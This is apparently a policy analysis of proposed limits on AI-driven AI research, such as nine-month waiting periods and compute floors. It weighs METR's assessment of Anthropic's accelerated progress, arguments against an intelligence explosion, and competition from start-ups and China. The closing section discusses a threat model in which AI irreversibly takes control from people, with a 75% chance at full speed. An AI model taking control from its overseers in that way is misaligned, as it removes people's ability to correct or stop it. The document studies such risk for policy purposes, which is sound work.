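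Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about how fast Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew. If it grew no faster than before, labour has already substituted for it to a large extent, and limiting the use of AI would slow research considerably. If it grew as fast as the researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli infers, the doubling is weak evidence about substitution. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments, so his explanation is still possible. He bases it on the company's incentives, though, and the actual figures are needed to confirm it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which might have helped, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment.

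Time can also be a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two obstacles to a fast feedback loop: a fixed supply of chips for experiments and the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. Forethought expects both to slow progress but finds plausible ways around them, so AI that can automate all AI research might still lead to dramatically better systems within months. The research group Epoch AI points out that a developer can run a huge number of AI researchers at once but can use them only if it can divide the work among them, and an experiment that depends on the result of another can't start until that one finishes.

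The rule's effect also depends on where past improvements came from. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress rest on thin data, and that relaxing some assumptions could change them by nearly a factor of ten. Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and much of the rest from a few methods that help only at large scale. AI can produce better data, so if data is the main source, a rule like SB 27's, which also delays training on a new model's output, would be more effective than one that only keeps the model away from researchers. If those methods are the main source, that would favor limits on computing power instead.

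### The case against fast self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, one of the critics of Fable 5's hidden filter, thinks AI will help to improve AI without setting off an intelligence explosion. His March essay *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) lists three conditions for an explosion: models must be able to keep building their successors, each generation must bring a larger gain than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects that friction will prevent all three from being met, and predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

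Lambert's first reason is that the research AI automates is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a fixed set of text. In *autoresearch*, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, agents run experiments on their own to reduce that error. But a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. Lambert says the best researchers make many ideas work together, improving several measures without damaging others. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

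He also expects research to get harder as models become more complicated. He borrows the phrase "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, made a mathematical version of this argument in 2014. He pointed out that chip companies had long used computers to design better computers without any runaway growth. He thought the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than the mind's intelligence. Suppose the work needed to design an AI rises with the square of its ability. An AI that doubles a company's research capacity would then lead to a successor only 1.41 times as able. The next two generations would improve by factors of 1.19 and 1.09, and the combined gain would approach a factor of two but never exceed it. If the work rose only in proportion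 to ability, each generation would be twice as able as the one before.

METR's assessment is some evidence against Lambert's prediction, but it doesn't refute it. Anthropic's pace of progress doubled in the year when he expected a steady trend, and METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, the gains METR measured were on well-specified tasks, where Lambert expected AI to help most, and a single doubling could be a step up to a new steady pace. The assessment doesn't settle Naam's question either, since his example allows some large early gains before the loop fades.

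Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. More capable models have clearly brought more research labour, but it is unclear how much that labour can achieve with a limited number of chips. Even without runaway acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

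Cotra considers a much faster outcome, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A waiting period would set a developer back most in her scenario and least in Lambert's. A sceptic would therefore give up fairly little by accepting the precaution, as the AI Futures Project claims. But a 14-day wait would be a weak precaution in Cotra's scenario too. If a company built five more models on the way to superintelligence, the waits would total at most 70 days.

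### What the different designs would do

A nine-month wait is longer than the time between models. Under such a rule, Anthropic's researchers would have to go back in December 2026 to models from about the time of Opus 4.6, released in February. METR's pilot suggests they would need nearly twice as long for some tasks as with Fable 5, and Anthropic has since released better models.

Compute floors would slow research immediately. The floors the AI Futures Project suggests would leave a developer the equivalent of about 10% of its computing power for capabilities research, including what it gains from published safety work. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company starts with 66%, so its share would fall by a factor of 6.6. In Greenblatt's model, cutting experiments alone by that factor would slow research to about 43% of its previous pace. AI agents also run on chips, so they would do less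 work too. If all labour fell by the same factor, the pace would drop to 15%. Human researchers would still be working, so the true figure should lie between the two, or lower once the smaller budget for training the models themselves is counted. On similar assumptions, a 90-day wait would leave the pace at nearly 80%.

The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to project the effects of its own proposals. In the projections, the compute floors start when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which they would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Compared with these floors, the nine-month rule allows faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. This is because a fixed share of computing power delays progress mostly early on, while a nine-month lag matters more as models improve faster.

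That timing favours the nine-month rule, because the project considers a month late in the process much more valuable than a month at the start. Later on, the risk is higher and researchers have more capable AI to help with safety. The floors are still the safer choice if computing power is the bottleneck.

The timing of the limits also matters. The group's members give median dates for Automated Coder from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive limits would do any good now. Starting earlier delays the arrival of Automated Coder more than it lengthens the dangerous period afterwards. But a government that waits may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after companies have passed it. All the members favour trying moderate limits now so that officials and auditors can learn how to run them.

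### Smaller companies and open models

Slowing the covered companies would achieve less if others overtook them. Apart from contractors who do a frontier developer's research for it, the most likely challengers in the United States are smaller companies that can use the newest coding agents without waiting. Their main weakness is a lack of computing power. In Greenblatt's model, a start-up with as much research labour as a frontier developer but a twentieth of the computing power for experiments would progress about a quarter as fast. It would need roughly 12 times the labour to keep up. Better agents could supply some of that labour, but they cost money.

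Epoch AI describes three ways for a company with little computing power to stay close to rivals with more. It can find better methods and data before they do, copy their innovations, or train on the output of their models. Only the first gives it a chance of taking the lead directly. The other two help it catch up, after which it might overtake them. These approaches narrow the gap only if they help the company with less computing power more than its rivals, because a method that helps both equally leaves a company with ten times the chips just as far ahead.

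A waiting period would let a start-up use a new model on the day of its release but make the developer that built it wait. The start-up's advantage would be small under a 14-day wait. Under a nine-month wait, the start-up would have a research tool several models ahead of the ones its largest competitors could use, and those competitors would have to rely on their chips to keep their lead.

A challenger could rent plenty of computing power. Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI computing power is outside the top developers, although those developers have been increasing theirs faster than the world total and may hold a much larger share within a few years. A compute floor that required frontier developers to use 70% of their chips for outside customers could increase the supply for rent, and some of the buyers would use it for AI research. A start-up with enough money could therefore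 grow quickly, though a spending threshold like SB 27's would eventually cover it.

Open models help outsiders less while developers sell their best models to everyone, because the models for sale are usually better. They become important when a company stops selling its models or filters its customers' requests. Nobody can withdraw an open model or stop its users from retraining it, so outsiders keep a tool at least that good. A rule that slowed frontier developers would probably slow the improvement of open models too, if their makers learn from those developers, but it would not take away the open models already published.

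### China

The most politically powerful objection is that an American rule would let China win. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in raw capabilities by about four to eight months. It also estimates that if the United States stopped completely, China would take about a year to catch up, roughly twice as long as Scher and colleagues expected in 2025.

China would need more time to catch up than the length of its current lag, because much of its progress depends on American work. Chinese companies distil American models and use methods that American researchers discovered, whether published or stolen. If American progress stopped, these companies would soon run out of American work to copy and would have to find further improvements themselves.

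The AI Futures Project's two estimates imply that China would move at roughly a third to two thirds of the present American pace, if it needs 12 months to cover ground that American companies covered in four to eight. An American rule that slowed progress by a fifth would still leave the United States moving faster than China could on its own. A strict compute floor would leave it moving more slowly than China. If the floor cut the American pace to 30% of today's, and China moved at 50% of today's American pace, China would close a six-month gap in 30 months. This calculation assumes constant speeds in both countries, but Chinese companies could speed up as their own AI improved.

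The rule would slow American developers most in the same conditions that make China a more serious competitor. American export rules limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and how much this slows them also depends on the disputed question of whether AI labour can replace computing power. If it can, the waiting period has a larger effect on American companies, and Chinese companies can make better use of the chips they have. If computing power is the bottleneck, the waiting period will not slow American companies much, and China will find it hard to catch up.

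Supporters reply that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from, and spies would have less advanced methods and weights to steal. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their secrets from a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might have it almost as soon as they do. A country that slowed down while quickly improving its security could end up with a larger lead when it matters most.

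The reply is stronger for compute floors than for waiting periods. A floor makes the best American model, and every copy of it, less capable than it would have been. A waiting period also does this, but it encourages companies to release each model before using it for their own research. A foreign company could then distil the model, or use it as a research assistant, while its developer was still waiting. The provider could block foreign customers or filter out AI research, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but that would bring back the false alarms that a general restriction causes. A long waiting period therefore requires good security for the models a company sells as well as the ones it keeps.

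Congress could also lift the limits if China was about to take the lead, and American companies would still have their chips and staff. China might introduce its own rules, because it has the same reasons to fear an AI that nobody controls. The AI Futures Project doesn't count on China doing so, and thinks that without an international agreement, a domestic slowdown could gain a year or so at most.

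The group considers even that worthwhile. In one example, it supposes that AI developed at full speed would take 1.5 years to go from Automated Coder to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that AI would irreversibly take control from people. It guesses that limits based on risk could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Those numbers describe the group's ideal rule and depend on its high estimate of the danger, so they are little help in predicting what a 60-day wait would achieve. Someone who thinks the danger is 1% would expect to gain much less from the same delay, and would still have to accept some risk of the United States losing its lead.
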